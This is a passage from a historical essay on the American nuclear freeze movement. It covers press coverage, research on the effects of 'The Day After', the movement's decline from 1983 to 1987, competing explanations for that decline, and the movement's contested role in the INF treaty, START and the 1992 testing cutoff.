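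These people may still have cared about nuclear war. Some may have believed that Reagan, who by then was promising negotiations, was more likely than Mondale to get an agreement. Others may have cared about the freeze but cared more about the economy. In either case, Reagan did not lose their votes by opposing the freeze.

### What the news covered

The national press ignored the Massachusetts referendum in 1980 and began covering the movement in March 1982. Wittner describes a rapid fall in coverage after 1983 but gives no figures, so the timing of the fall is better established than its steepness.

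Researchers often measure coverage by counting index entries. Fiske cites a count from the Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature, a magazine index, as an indicator of public interest in nuclear war. The method is easy and consistent over decades, but it counts a cover story the same as a short item and omits television. A count of articles on nuclear war can also stay high while reporters lose interest in the freeze. In late 1983, for example, magazines ran many articles about nuclear war because of a television film.

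How reporters covered the movement may have mattered as much as how often they covered it. Andrew Rojecki's dissertation, *Arms control movements and the media*, compares news of the freeze from 1981 to 1984 with news of the campaign for a nuclear test ban from 1957 to 1963. He found that the space that journalists gave each movement depended on their outlets' editorial policy and on what the administration was doing. He argues that because the news followed debates among officials, both movements got their issue onto the agenda but not the policy they wanted.

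The early history of the freeze mostly fits this account. National reporters began covering the movement only after Haig and other officials had made nuclear war a news story, and at about the time Kennedy and Hatfield took up the freeze in Congress.

Rojecki also found that journalists had changed their view of who was qualified to join the debate. During the test-ban campaign, they had hardly questioned whether people with moral authority could take part. By the 1980s, they were more likely to defer to experts, even those with a partisan interest. This particularly hurt the freeze because Forsberg had designed it to avoid technical arguments, and bishops and town meetings had little to contribute when reporters asked whether it was technically sound.

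Rojecki thinks television did somewhat better than the elite newspapers because its reports were so simple that they tended to reach the basic issues. But he adds that none of the press, the Democrats in Congress or the movement used this opportunity to challenge the reasoning behind Reagan's policy. In his later book, *Silencing the Opposition*, he attributes the difference between the two periods partly to changes in public opinion and foreign policy, not only to journalists.

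Entman and Rojecki (1993), in *Freezing out the public*, use the freeze to explain how news media can keep the public passive, and even supportive, when the government opposes what a stable majority wants. The polls confirm that this majority existed and was mostly passive, but it is harder to establish that the news made it passive. Fiske notes that most Americans take almost no part in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue, so most freeze supporters might have stayed inactive even with better coverage. The Time poll of December 1982 is stronger evidence for Entman and Rojecki's argument. If 39 percent of voters believed a charge that the FBI and CIA could not support, the news had at least failed to correct it.

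### "The Day After"

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas. Overpeck estimates that about 100 million people watched, which made it the most-watched television film up to that time. It reached 46 percent of homes with a television. The survivors in the film lose their hair and teeth, farmers scoff at official advice to scrape off the poisoned topsoil, and the main character, a doctor, dies in the ruins of his home.

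ABC called the film apolitical. The filmmakers had turned down the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, but they also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, had relied on Schell's book and *The Last Epidemic*, the film that freeze groups had been showing for two years. Nicholas Meyer, the director, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar."

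Freeze groups expected a great deal from ABC's television film The Day After. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one activist told the New York Times. The groups obtained advance copies and sent out kits for viewing parties, which they hoped would draw in churches and schools. The freeze campaign and SANE wanted local advertisements to carry the telephone numbers of local organizers, so that worried viewers could call someone nearby. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs around the time of the broadcast.

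Conservatives expected the film to have much the same effect, and they dreaded it. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria." Right after the film, ABC interviewed George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that preventing it had been American policy for decades.

### What the film changed

So many researchers studied the film that Fiske treats it as a test case for media influence. Researchers have rarely focused so heavily on one subject since. Kause et al. (2026) reviewed research on how people respond to nuclear weapons and found mostly scattered, one-off studies.

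More than a dozen papers on *The Day After* looked for a change in people's policy preferences, including their opinions on arms control and defense spending, and none found one. The researchers used national, local and classroom samples and questioned people minutes, days or months after the broadcast.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, conducted random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast, on the same evening. They found no shift in views of nuclear war or the arms buildup, but a gain for Reagan, which they compared to the way people rally around a president in a crisis. Overpeck also mentions a poll in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies rose after the film. Shultz's appearance may have contributed, since viewers who kept watching saw a calm secretary of state agree with the film's message.

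Surveying people on the same evening makes it unlikely that some other event caused the change. But the film had been in the news for weeks, and the researchers could not detect any effect that the publicity had before their first calls.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and questioned the same people again afterward. Nuclear war was now more on people's minds, and more of them intended to do something about it, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity.

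That is plausible, but the Soviet walkout from the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles is another possible explanation. It happened on November 23, three days after the broadcast, and gave anyone interviewed after that date a new reason to think about nuclear war, whether or not they had seen the film or read about it.

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, whose results Fiske describes, found that the film had a stronger effect on the thoughts and worries of less-educated viewers. People who had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others also spent more time thinking about nuclear war. Viewers became more pessimistic about medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival, but their policy preferences did not change.

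There were good reasons for policy preferences not to change. About three-quarters of the public already favored a freeze, so there were few people left to convert, and the film never mentioned the proposal. Viewers could also interpret the film to fit what they already believed. The MacNeil/Lehrer program followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue, and both came away more convinced of their positions. A 1970 documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had produced very similar results, raising anxiety without changing policy views.

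The salience of nuclear war faded after several weeks. In that time *The Day After* produced less action than either side had expected. ABC received only about 1,000 calls, and Fiske found no flood of mail or calls to Washington, although Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls and that more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. People also called antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

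Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to do anything about nuclear war after the film than before it, which was their most discouraging result for the movement. Other studies in Fiske's review found no change in this feeling, so the result is uncertain. If it is right, the film made people think more about nuclear war, as activists did, but weakened the belief that they could do something about it, which was what led activists to act.

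Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed." Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting the new missiles in Europe and ordered faster research on SDI.

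## The movement's decline, 1983–1987

In May 1983 the House passed the weakened freeze resolution, and less than three weeks later it released money for the MX missile. The freeze campaign had planned how to get its proposal into Congress, but had not agreed on what to do if the House voted yes and the government kept building missiles.

Many local groups wanted to concentrate on the Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO was about to deploy in Western Europe. European activists had complained that the Americans gave these missiles too little attention, as Kemper notes in *More Than a FREEZE*, a history of the campaign. In June, under pressure from its local groups, the campaign's national committee decided to ask Congress to delay the deployment for a year to give negotiators more time. Ronald Dellums, a California Democrat, offered a delay as an amendment to the defense bill on July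 26, and the amendment lost 320 to 101, according to Santese. At least 177 of the 278 members who had voted for the freeze in May therefore did not vote for the delay. The delay would have bound only the United States, and it had always been much harder to win support for demands on one side alone.

In October about half a million people marched against the missiles in each of The Hague, Rome and Bonn, and 400,000 marched in London. The British and West German parliaments approved the missiles anyway, and the first ones arrived in November. On November 23 the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles and threatened to deploy more of its own. A U.S. government survey in December found that 56 percent of West Germans and 73 percent of Italians opposed the American missiles.

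The deployment also made the freeze less attractive to people who cared about Europe. Until November, an immediate freeze would have kept out all 572 planned missiles. Afterward, it would have blocked the remaining missiles but left those already deployed in place until the two governments negotiated reductions.

In December Kehler wrote to supporters that the campaign's allies in Congress had drawn it into the national debate before it had built enough local support. He also criticized the resolution for relying on Reagan to propose a freeze, letting deployment continue during negotiations, and having no connection to the weapons budget, which Congress controlled.

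### The quick freeze

About 600 activists met in St. Louis on December 2–4, 1983, for the campaign's fourth national conference. They adopted a more limited demand, called the quick freeze. Congress would cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. A comprehensive freeze remained the long-term goal.

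Congress could pass a quick freeze without waiting for a treaty. A quick freeze was also easier to verify because it left out production, which many members of Congress doubted anyone could check without inspectors. But the "Call" had asked for an end to production, and many activists and national peace groups believed a halt to production could be verified too.

The rebellion began in Massachusetts, where the movement had won its first votes. George Sommaripa, who had drawn up the original 1980–1984 schedule with Forsberg, led a delegation that refused to work for the quick freeze. In February 1984 he asked the national committee to let Massachusetts pursue a funding cutoff that also covered production. The committee refused, fearing that two bills would confuse supporters and divide their efforts. It also voted down a milder motion that praised the Massachusetts campaign and asked it to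 follow the national strategy. Then it reaffirmed the campaign's founding principle of "local self-determination with national coordination," although those two aims now conflicted.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The quick freeze would have allowed stockpiling, and Forsberg had included production in the "Call" to prevent that. But the comprehensive freeze had just gone as far as it could in Congress, and insisting on it again would probably have produced another symbolic vote.

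In April, Kennedy, Hatfield, Markey and Leach announced the Arms Race Moratorium Act. It gave the president 90 days to propose a moratorium to Moscow. If he did not, and the Soviet Union announced that it would observe one, the bill would cut off American funding for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and antisatellite weapons. The president could restore the funding by certifying that the Soviets had broken the moratorium. Cortright, at SANE, worried about how a hostile president might use that power. The sponsors left out the Pershing II because they thought it was too controversial. The omission of the European missiles and of weapons production disappointed many of the activists who would have to lobby for the bill.

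By June the bill had 120 sponsors in the House, but it made little progress in the Senate, where it had started with only five. Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, then offered a weaker version, which let the president avoid the cutoff by declaring that he had proposed a moratorium in good faith and failed to get one. Pell's version attracted more senators, and the campaign switched its support to it over the summer. In September the Massachusetts activists persuaded Nicholas Mavroules, a Democrat from their state, to introduce a comprehensive bill in the House. With its supporters split among three bills, the campaign gave up on getting a vote that year.

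That autumn, Kennedy offered the old non-binding resolution again, against the campaign's wishes, and the Senate rejected it by 55 to 42. The freeze had lost by 58 to 40 a year earlier, so it had not lost ground in the Senate, even though its supporters could no longer agree on a bill.

### Local groups, lobbyists and protesters

In June 1984 Kehler admitted in an article in Nuclear Times, the movement's magazine, that the informal cooperation of 1982 and 1983 had broken down. He mostly blamed his own campaign, which had put its effort into local groups and neglected its relations with other national organizations. He proposed a permanent federation with the freeze campaign at its head. Only SANE responded favorably. The other groups turned him down, partly because they found the campaign's focus too narrow and partly because they thought it was too involved in elections.

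The loose structure that had helped the campaign grow now made it hard to change direction. The national office was asking local groups to lobby for something other than the "Call," but had no authority over those that preferred the original.

Activists also differed over methods, and some had never put much faith in resolutions. *Framing Matters* (Common Dreams, 2012) describes how its writer came to the movement as a graduate student through nonviolent protests rather than through the freeze. The protests took place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had designed about half of the American nuclear arsenal, and led to days or weeks in the county jail.

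Kemper describes the nonviolence groups as a separate branch of the peace movement, alongside the arms control lobbyists and the opponents of American intervention in Central America. Members of the nonviolence groups saw society's acceptance of violence as the main obstacle to peace, so a treaty that left 50,000 warheads in place would not have satisfied them. The freeze campaign had spent years courting Republicans, unions and city councils, and mass arrests could have frightened them away.

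This seems to have been more a division of labor than an open feud. Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that trespassing at a test site takes intense commitment, while an election campaign takes large numbers of people, so it can make sense for different groups to take on different tasks. SANE and the more radical Committee for Non-Violent Action had deliberately divided the work this way. But when the freeze campaign put its resources into the 1984 election, it had little to offer people who distrusted politicians.

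### Freeze Voter '84

As a nonprofit, the campaign could not legally raise money for candidates, so in June 1983 its leaders set up a separate political action committee, Freeze Voter '84. Forsberg chaired the board, and Bill Curry, who had run for Congress as a Democrat in 1982, became its director that November.

Seven of the eight Democrats running for president said they favored a freeze, which made it harder to choose among them. Forsberg said publicly that Alan Cranston, George McGovern and Jesse Jackson were the best candidates for the movement. Curry wanted Walter Mondale, Carter's vice president. Local activists increasingly favored Gary Hart, a Colorado senator whose commitment to the freeze many on the board doubted. The board decided to test the candidates by asking whether they supported the quick freeze, but Hart, Mondale and Jackson all said yes. The board then put off its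 endorsement until after the Democratic convention had nominated Mondale, too late to affect the choice.

Supporters had failed to get a freeze into the Democratic platform in 1980, but the 1984 platform included much of what they wanted. It promised that on January 20, 1985, a Democratic president would challenge the Soviet Union to join a temporary moratorium much like the quick freeze, and would then negotiate a comprehensive freeze. Forsberg's original plan had put electoral politics last, in 1984, so on paper the movement was on schedule.

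The movement still had an impressive electoral organization when it was supposedly dying. Freeze Voter had 40 affiliated committees in 32 states. Its national office raised $1.49 million and the state committees raised $2.6 million, about $4.1 million in all, or roughly a hundred times the freeze campaign's first-year budget. About 20,000 volunteers turned out for election day.

Mondale was a difficult candidate for the freeze movement. In January he had refused to promise a comprehensive freeze in his first hundred days. In a televised debate on October 21 he said he would give up the MX and the B-1 bomber but supported the Pershing II, cruise missiles, Trident submarines, a new small missile and the Stealth bomber. Forsberg later complained to ZNetwork that Mondale "didn't offer to stop anything." That was unfair, since he had offered to give up the MX and the B-1, but a real freeze would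 have stopped several of the weapons he supported. By October many volunteers had given up on the presidential race and were working for congressional candidates.

Reagan won 49 states. Freeze Voter pointed out that 25 of the 37 House candidates it backed had won, along with four of its eight Senate candidates: Tom Harkin, John Kerry, Carl Levin and Paul Simon. Simon's win was probably especially satisfying because he defeated Charles Percy, a sponsor of the build-down. But Freeze Voter chose which candidates to back, and some would have won without it, so the totals are weak evidence of its influence. Nuclear Times compared the result with what the movement had been saying all year and judged it a failure.

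### The merger with SANE

By the end of 1984 the freeze campaign had run out of money and volunteers, according to Kemper, and it never found another slogan that everyone could work with. The wider peace movement was stronger. In 1986 about 500 American peace groups had budgets above $30,000, many of them working on issues other than nuclear weapons. That year several hundred people joined the Great Peace March from Los Angeles to Washington.

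SANE had been the only group to welcome Kehler's call for unity. The two organizations complemented each other. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes the freeze campaign as specializing in local organizing and SANE as more concerned with policy. SANE, founded in 1957, was also well known. The two merged in 1987 and took the name Peace Action in 1993.

Wittner cites the merger as evidence that the campaign survived, and Peace Action did become the country's largest grassroots disarmament group. But an organization can outlast public attention, and Wittner also writes that the movement dropped out of sight in the late 1980s. The merger looks like a response to the decline, although Kehler had suggested something similar five months before Mondale lost.

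### Rival explanations

David Meyer offers the most developed account of why the movement faded. He argues that a movement against nuclear weapons grows when people lose faith in the experts and officials who manage them, and shrinks when political institutions appear able to cope again, even if they haven't solved the problem. Once Congress is debating a freeze and the president is talking about arms control, marching seems less urgent and moderate supporters drop out. Meyer rejects the idea that people simply get tired of an issue.

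In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) connects this process with James Madison and the way American political institutions deal with dissidents. The process resembles co-optation, but nobody has to intend it. Kennedy's support for the freeze was presumably sincere, but it still moved the issue from town halls to a congressional committee.

Some of the movement's members agree with much of this. Cortright told ZNetwork that social movements' "very success will lead people to forget about them." *Remembering June 12*, an essay in The Nation marking the anniversary of the Central Park rally, also attributes the movement's decline partly to its success, but adds that the reasons may be unknowable.

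The sociologist Robert Benford studied what he called frame disputes within the movement, which are arguments among allies about what the problem is, what to do about it, and how to present it to the public. The quarrel over the quick freeze was partly about what to do. The earlier dispute over Harold Willens's decision to cut social spending from the California measure was about presentation. Benford found that such disputes destroyed some groups and strengthened others.

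Thomas Rochon and Meyer, who edited a book on the freeze in 1997, treat the movement as a coalition. This helps explain why it grew so quickly, since each church, union or peace group brought its own members. But the groups joined for different reasons. Some wanted a modest arms control agreement, and others hoped to end American militarism. They could all sign the "Call," but their differences mattered once Congress had acted on it and they had to decide what to do next.

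Santese emphasizes fear, arguing that Reagan's softer language and his promise of a missile shield reassured the public and made people harder to mobilize. She points out that Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and afterward asked about SDI instead.

Journalists also lost interest, and Kemper argues that the freeze had less news value as an arms treaty came closer. Finally, many activists had treated the 1984 election as the decisive contest, and they lost it. Forsberg thought the Democrats had co-opted the movement by paying lip service to the freeze. In her view, progress in arms control during Reagan's second term and the usual fragmenting of the peace movement then ended it.

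### What came before the fall in coverage

Public support for the freeze did not collapse, so these explanations do not need to account for one. In a 1984 Gallup poll, 78 percent of Americans still favored a bilateral, verifiable freeze. Media coverage declined first and mobilization followed, so the drop in mobilization cannot have caused the initial drop in coverage.

The weak point in any such test is that Wittner gives no counts to support his claim that coverage fell after 1983. Kemper's chart of how often the word "freeze" appears in Google's collection of digitized books peaks in 1983, which is consistent with Wittner's date. But books appear months or years after the events they describe, and the chart also includes unrelated uses of the word.

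| Date | Event | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | Kennedy and Hatfield take the freeze to the Senate | Absorption into ordinary politics |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI | Reduced fear |
| May 1983 | The House passes the freeze resolution, then funds the MX | Absorption |
| October 1983 | The Senate rejects the freeze | Absorption; loss of news interest |
| November 1983 | NATO's missiles arrive and the Soviets leave the talks | Counts against absorption and reduced fear |
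| December 1983 – September 1984 | Activists divide over the quick freeze | Disputes over message; coalition strain |
| After 1983 | Coverage falls rapidly | |
| November 1984 | Mondale loses | Electoral defeat |
| End of 1984 | The campaign runs out of money and volunteers | |
| 1987 | The campaign merges with SANE | |

If Wittner's date is right, Mondale's defeat came too late to start the decline, because coverage had already been falling for much of 1984. The defeat explains the next stage much better, since it left the campaign with no money, tired volunteers and four more years of a president who opposed the freeze. The presidential race may also have pushed the freeze out of the news before the election. That fall, the director of Freeze Voter in New Jersey complained that reporters preferred to write about abortion, the deficit and the economy.

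The prospect of a treaty came later still. In 1984 the superpowers were not negotiating about medium-range missiles, and they did not sign an agreement on them until 1987. Kemper's argument about news value can help explain why the press did not resume covering the freeze in the second half of the decade, but not why it stopped.

Internal disputes cannot explain the decline by themselves, because the movement always had them. Delegates to the founding conference in 1981 argued about what the freeze was for, and Willens angered purists in 1982, when the movement was at its height. The quick freeze dispute was more damaging and came at about the right time to explain the decline, but it began because the campaign's first strategy had already failed in Congress. Meyer observes that allied groups cooperate more easily when a movement is growing and compete when resources are scarce. The decline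 therefore probably caused some of the strain, which then made the decline worse.

The evidence on fear is mixed. Tension between the superpowers was very high in late 1983. Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing 269 people, and in January 1984 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from four to three minutes to midnight. In a New York Times/CBS poll that month, 20 percent of Americans named the risk of war as the country's main problem, and 19 percent named unemployment. So war was still a leading public concern at about the time coverage began to fall.

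People may have blamed Reagan less for the risk of nuclear war, however. In early November 1983, 57 percent of respondents to a Washington Post poll thought that he was making nuclear war more likely. The share fell to 43 percent after *The Day After* and George Shultz's calm interview on November 20. A change that large within three weeks could be temporary. But the freeze campaign had grown largely because Reagan and his officials frightened people, so it could lose recruits if people trusted him more, even if they feared war as much as before. Santese's argument is stronger as a claim that the public was reassured about Reagan than as a claim that it became less afraid overall.

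Meyer's explanation fits the dates best. By the end of October 1983, just before coverage declined, Congress had taken up the freeze, amended it, passed it in one chamber and rejected it in the other. But the Geneva talks then collapsed. Meyer lists the breakdown of arms talks among the events that can start a movement, so on his theory the winter of 1983–84 should have been a good time to recruit. He could answer that appearances matter more than results, and that by January Reagan was sounding conciliatory and nearly every Democratic candidate had endorsed the freeze. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because politicians nearly always appear to be doing something.

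Andrew Rojecki found that news coverage followed debates among officials, which suggests a simpler link. Reporters had covered the freeze because Congress was fighting over it. That fight ended with the Senate vote, and the campaign spent the following year arguing about which bill to support without getting a vote on the quick freeze. On this account, the movement gained a national audience in 1982 because it had been absorbed into ordinary politics, and for the same reason it lost that audience once politicians moved on.

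A monthly count of news stories about the freeze would help to test this. A sharp drop between November 1983 and February 1984 would suggest that the end of the fight in Congress was the cause. If coverage held up until the summer of 1984, the presidential race and the quarrel over the quick freeze would be more likely causes.

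## The freeze and the arms treaties, 1985–1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, a few months after the freeze campaign ran out of money and volunteers. Over the next six years, he and two American presidents agreed to the deepest nuclear cuts in history. This timing makes it harder to credit the movement for the cuts. The abolition group NuclearBan.US points out in *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* that Reagan's policy did not change much until toward the end of his second term, long after most of the visible protest had died down.

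### What the superpowers agreed

On August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests. Reagan did not join him, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium through 1986, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and in October he met Reagan at Reykjavik. According to Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Reagan suggested, without consulting his secretary of state or his allies, that they eliminate nuclear weapons by 1996. Gorbachev agreed, provided the United States gave up testing parts of its missile defense in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

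At Reykjavik Gorbachev had insisted on a single package covering medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and SDI. In February 1987 he offered to settle the medium-range missiles separately, and on December 8 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The two countries signed START on July 31, 1991.

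| Step | What it did | How it differed from a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Stopped Soviet underground tests | Bound one side and covered only testing |
| INF treaty, 1987 | Eliminated a class of land-based missiles | Removed existing missiles but put no limit on other weapons |
| START, 1991 | Cut both sides' long-range forces deeply | Let both sides build new weapons within its limits |
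| U.S. testing law, 1992 | Stopped American tests | Covered only testing |

At the INF signing, Reagan said that the treaty, unlike earlier ones, "didn't simply codify the status quo" (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). A freeze would have kept the status quo in place until the two governments negotiated reductions.

Wittner is too generous to the freeze campaign when he writes that, with help from other disarmament groups, it had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. By then, he says, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their arsenals. But Knopf (2004) notes in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* that the United States never offered the freeze to the Soviet Union. The arms race also stopped partly because the Soviet Union dissolved, ten months before Congress ended American testing in October 1992.

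One old objection to the freeze, that the Soviet Union would never accept on-site inspection, proved wrong. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that in March 1987 the Soviets proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," which went well beyond what the United States would accept. A Reagan administration official explained during the ratification hearings that the INF treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads because checking this would have been too intrusive. By then, American reluctance might have been the greater obstacle to verifying a freeze.

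### Pressure on Reagan

The movement's effect on Reagan is clearest in 1982, when he softened his language and hurried to open the START talks. It is harder to show that the pressure lasted long enough to affect the treaties signed in 1987 and 1991.

Wittner found some evidence that it did. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's 1984 re-election plan, recalled that fear of nuclear war was still "a huge vulnerability" for the president, and that Mondale seemed "within striking distance" that summer. After the election, Shultz warned Reagan that Congress "will not support key weapons systems without meaningful negotiations." Officials evidently still felt constrained after the freeze campaign had collapsed.

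The zero option shows how a protest can affect policy years later. When Reagan offered in 1981 to cancel the new NATO missiles if the Soviets removed theirs, a State Department official told the peace activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea from your banners." Few of the proposal's backers wanted it to succeed. According to Cortright's account in The Nation, Haig told the National Security Council, "We wouldn't want a zero option even if we could have it." Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, went along with it, hoping the Soviets would never accept. In March 1983 the administration shelved it and proposed equal numbers of missiles on each side.

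Gorbachev then accepted the zero option. Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite," because the administration had defended the offer throughout the fight over deployment. Protest had prompted officials to make a proposal largely for show, and it still stood when Gorbachev agreed to it. This explains the delay between the marches and the treaty better than any theory of continuous pressure.

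Europeans deserve most of the credit for the zero option, since it was European protesters whose banners called for it. Writers who credit "the movement" with the INF treaty often combine the European peace movement and the American freeze campaign, which had different demands.

Knopf argues that protest had a broader influence, not only hastening the first talks but also leading the administration to work to restart them after they broke down in 1983. Because the military buildup continued, U.S. policy combined firmness with reassurance, a mixture that studies of international crises find works more often than either bullying or conciliation. Knopf adds that if the United States had seemed implacably hostile, the Soviet leadership might have hesitated to choose a reformer like Gorbachev, or to back his reforms afterward. That inference is reasonable, but he cites no one involved in the choice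 who gave this as a reason.

### Money for missiles

Congress could refuse to pay for weapons even while Reagan refused a freeze. Wittner and Cortright both stress that Congress cut the MX program from 200 missiles to 50. Measuring from 200 somewhat overstates the activists' influence, because Reagan's own Scowcroft Commission had asked for only 100 in 1983, but Congress still halved that number.

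The cut made a treaty more attractive to American officials. At a 1993 conference, Shultz said that the United States basically could not deploy new land-based intercontinental missiles, where the Soviet Union was strong, and that this had always been an argument for pushing hard on START. Frank Carlucci, who had been Reagan's national security adviser, agreed that the trouble with the MX "tended to drive the arms control process." If they were right, part of the pressure for START came from a failure of the American buildup, which gave the United States more to gain from limiting Soviet missiles.

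The freeze movement was only partly responsible for this failure. The MX also had serious basing problems, and a separate campaign against the missile ran parallel to the freeze. The missile's failure was also just one of the reasons for START.

The freeze movement has a stronger claim to credit for limits on nuclear testing. In August 1986 the House passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Edward Markey, who had sponsored the freeze resolution in 1982, also worked on this measure. It took six more years to get enough support in the Senate. The law that George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 stopped American testing and required the government to negotiate a treaty banning all tests. Countries signed that treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, but every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has observed it since 1998,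 according to von Hippel and colleagues.

Cortright sees the testing cutoff as the "quick freeze" put into practice. The two are closely alike, since the cutoff used Congress's control of spending to carry out part of the original demand. In a 2025 essay for the Kroc Institute, he credits American Peace Test with starting the campaign for the cutoff. The freeze led more directly to this law on testing than to either of the famous treaties or any other lasting change in American policy.

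### Gorbachev and the scientists

Western scientists could reach Gorbachev more easily than Western marchers could. According to von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in the exchanges, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov organized a committee of scientists after Reagan announced SDI, and the committee wrote to American colleagues to ask whether they still opposed missile defenses. Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, replied that they did, and the two groups began visiting each other. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became his close adviser soon afterward.

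The exchanges most clearly affected the argument about testing. Opponents of a test ban said that the Soviet Union could hide an explosion in a huge, deep cavern, reducing its seismic signal by a factor of 300. Seismologists answered that they could detect small explosions by recording higher frequencies than they normally used for earthquakes. In September 1979, a Norwegian station had recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake filled the lower-frequency record, but the test stood out as a spike in the higher band.

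In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organization and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought approval from his government over a weekend and signed the agreement. The American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9, and the House voted for the testing moratorium in August.

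Von Hippel and colleagues write that this display of Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. They are judging their own work, but the order of events supports their claim, and the stations addressed a specific objection that members of Congress had heard for years.

A later experiment addressed one of the freeze's hardest verification problems, how to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. American negotiators had said this was impossible without intrusive inspection. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser for a day, and a detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from the cruiser's nuclear warheads from up to 70 meters away.

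None of this shows that the freeze campaign influenced Gorbachev. The scientists' contacts grew out of SDI and older conversations among senior physicists. Von Hippel and colleagues compare the 1985 moratorium to one Nikita Khrushchev declared in 1958, not to the "Call."

Wittner makes the bolder claim that Gorbachev was responding to the advice of antinuclear activists when he separated the issue of medium-range missiles from SDI, the decision that produced the INF treaty. He quotes notes from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, in which Gorbachev calls the move "our response to the state of public opinion around the world."

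The other documents from that week complicate this. On February 25, 1987, the day before the Politburo decided, Gorbachev's ally Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memo urging the change. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. He said that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, that the right wing was running the administration, and that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He also argued that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe. The test took place on the day the Politburo met, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his colleagues that they needed to restore Europeans' trust.

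Public opinion was therefore a reason, though apparently not the main one. They were worried about European opinion of Soviet behavior in 1987, not about the American freeze of 1982. Scientists and dissidents also mattered. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, neither of whom believed SDI would work, helped persuade Gorbachev to fear it less. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, argued publicly for a separate treaty that month or shortly before, at a forum Gorbachev had convened.

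### Strength, weakness and conviction

"We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush said in 1992. "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." His claim has considerable merit for the INF treaty. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that NATO's 1979 decision rested on the premise that arms control had to begin with a buildup. According to a 2016 Brookings analysis, most observers thought the Soviets hoped public opposition would stop NATO's missile deployment. If so, the protests gave Moscow a reason to wait, and any help they gave toward a treaty came later.

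Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty removed "a pistol held to our head," meaning the Pershing II. If a freeze had taken effect in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept its SS-20s, and the United States would have had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade for them. The Soviets would then probably have had little reason to give up so much for missiles the freeze had already blocked.

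Yet when the Pershings arrived in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. Knopf points out that Reagan faced four Soviet leaders. Brezhnev and Andropov answered his pressure with harsh rhetoric and a higher state of alert, Konstantin Chernenko changed little, and only Gorbachev made large concessions. If American pressure had been enough, one of the others should have shown signs of giving way. The comparison is imperfect, since Gorbachev faced a milder Reagan than Brezhnev had, but it counts heavily against the idea that the buildup alone produced the concessions.

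Soviet economic weakness is a better explanation, particularly for Gorbachev's hurry. Before Reykjavik he told his colleagues that they would lose another round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities." He hoped to avoid that round and spend the money on domestic reform. Reagan's buildup had not already bankrupted the Soviet Union, which never raised its military spending to match it. According to Zubok, Soviet designers calculated that countermeasures to SDI would cost a tenth as much as SDI itself.

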